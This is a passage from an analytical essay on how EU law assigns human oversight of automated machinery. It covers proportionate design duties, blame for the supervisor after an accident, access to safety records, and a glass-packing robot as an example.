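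Defenders of the law can reply that it requires the provider to design measures in proportion to risk and autonomy. The Machinery Regulation strengthens this reply because it bars a manufacturer from using a warning to the supervisor in place of a protective measure it could have built. According to the IAPP article, human oversight is also not meant to cover every aspect of risk management.

This is a good answer to the claim that the law demands impossible reactions, but it does less to address the worry about blame, because a requirement for proportionate design does not determine whom an employer or a court holds responsible after an accident. The safety data that some machines must record might show that the supervisor had no time to act. However, the Machinery Regulation provides for these records only to demonstrate to a national authority that the machine complies, so it gives an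 accused supervisor no obvious way to obtain them.

Manufacturers could reduce the problem by stating in the instructions which hazards the supervisor should handle and how much time the supervisor has to respond. For the glass-packing robot, the manufacturer might ask the supervisor to stop the job within a few minutes if breakages rise, and state that nobody watching the robot can react in time to catch a slipping glass. If a glass did slip, an investigator would then have to ask why the gripper let go.
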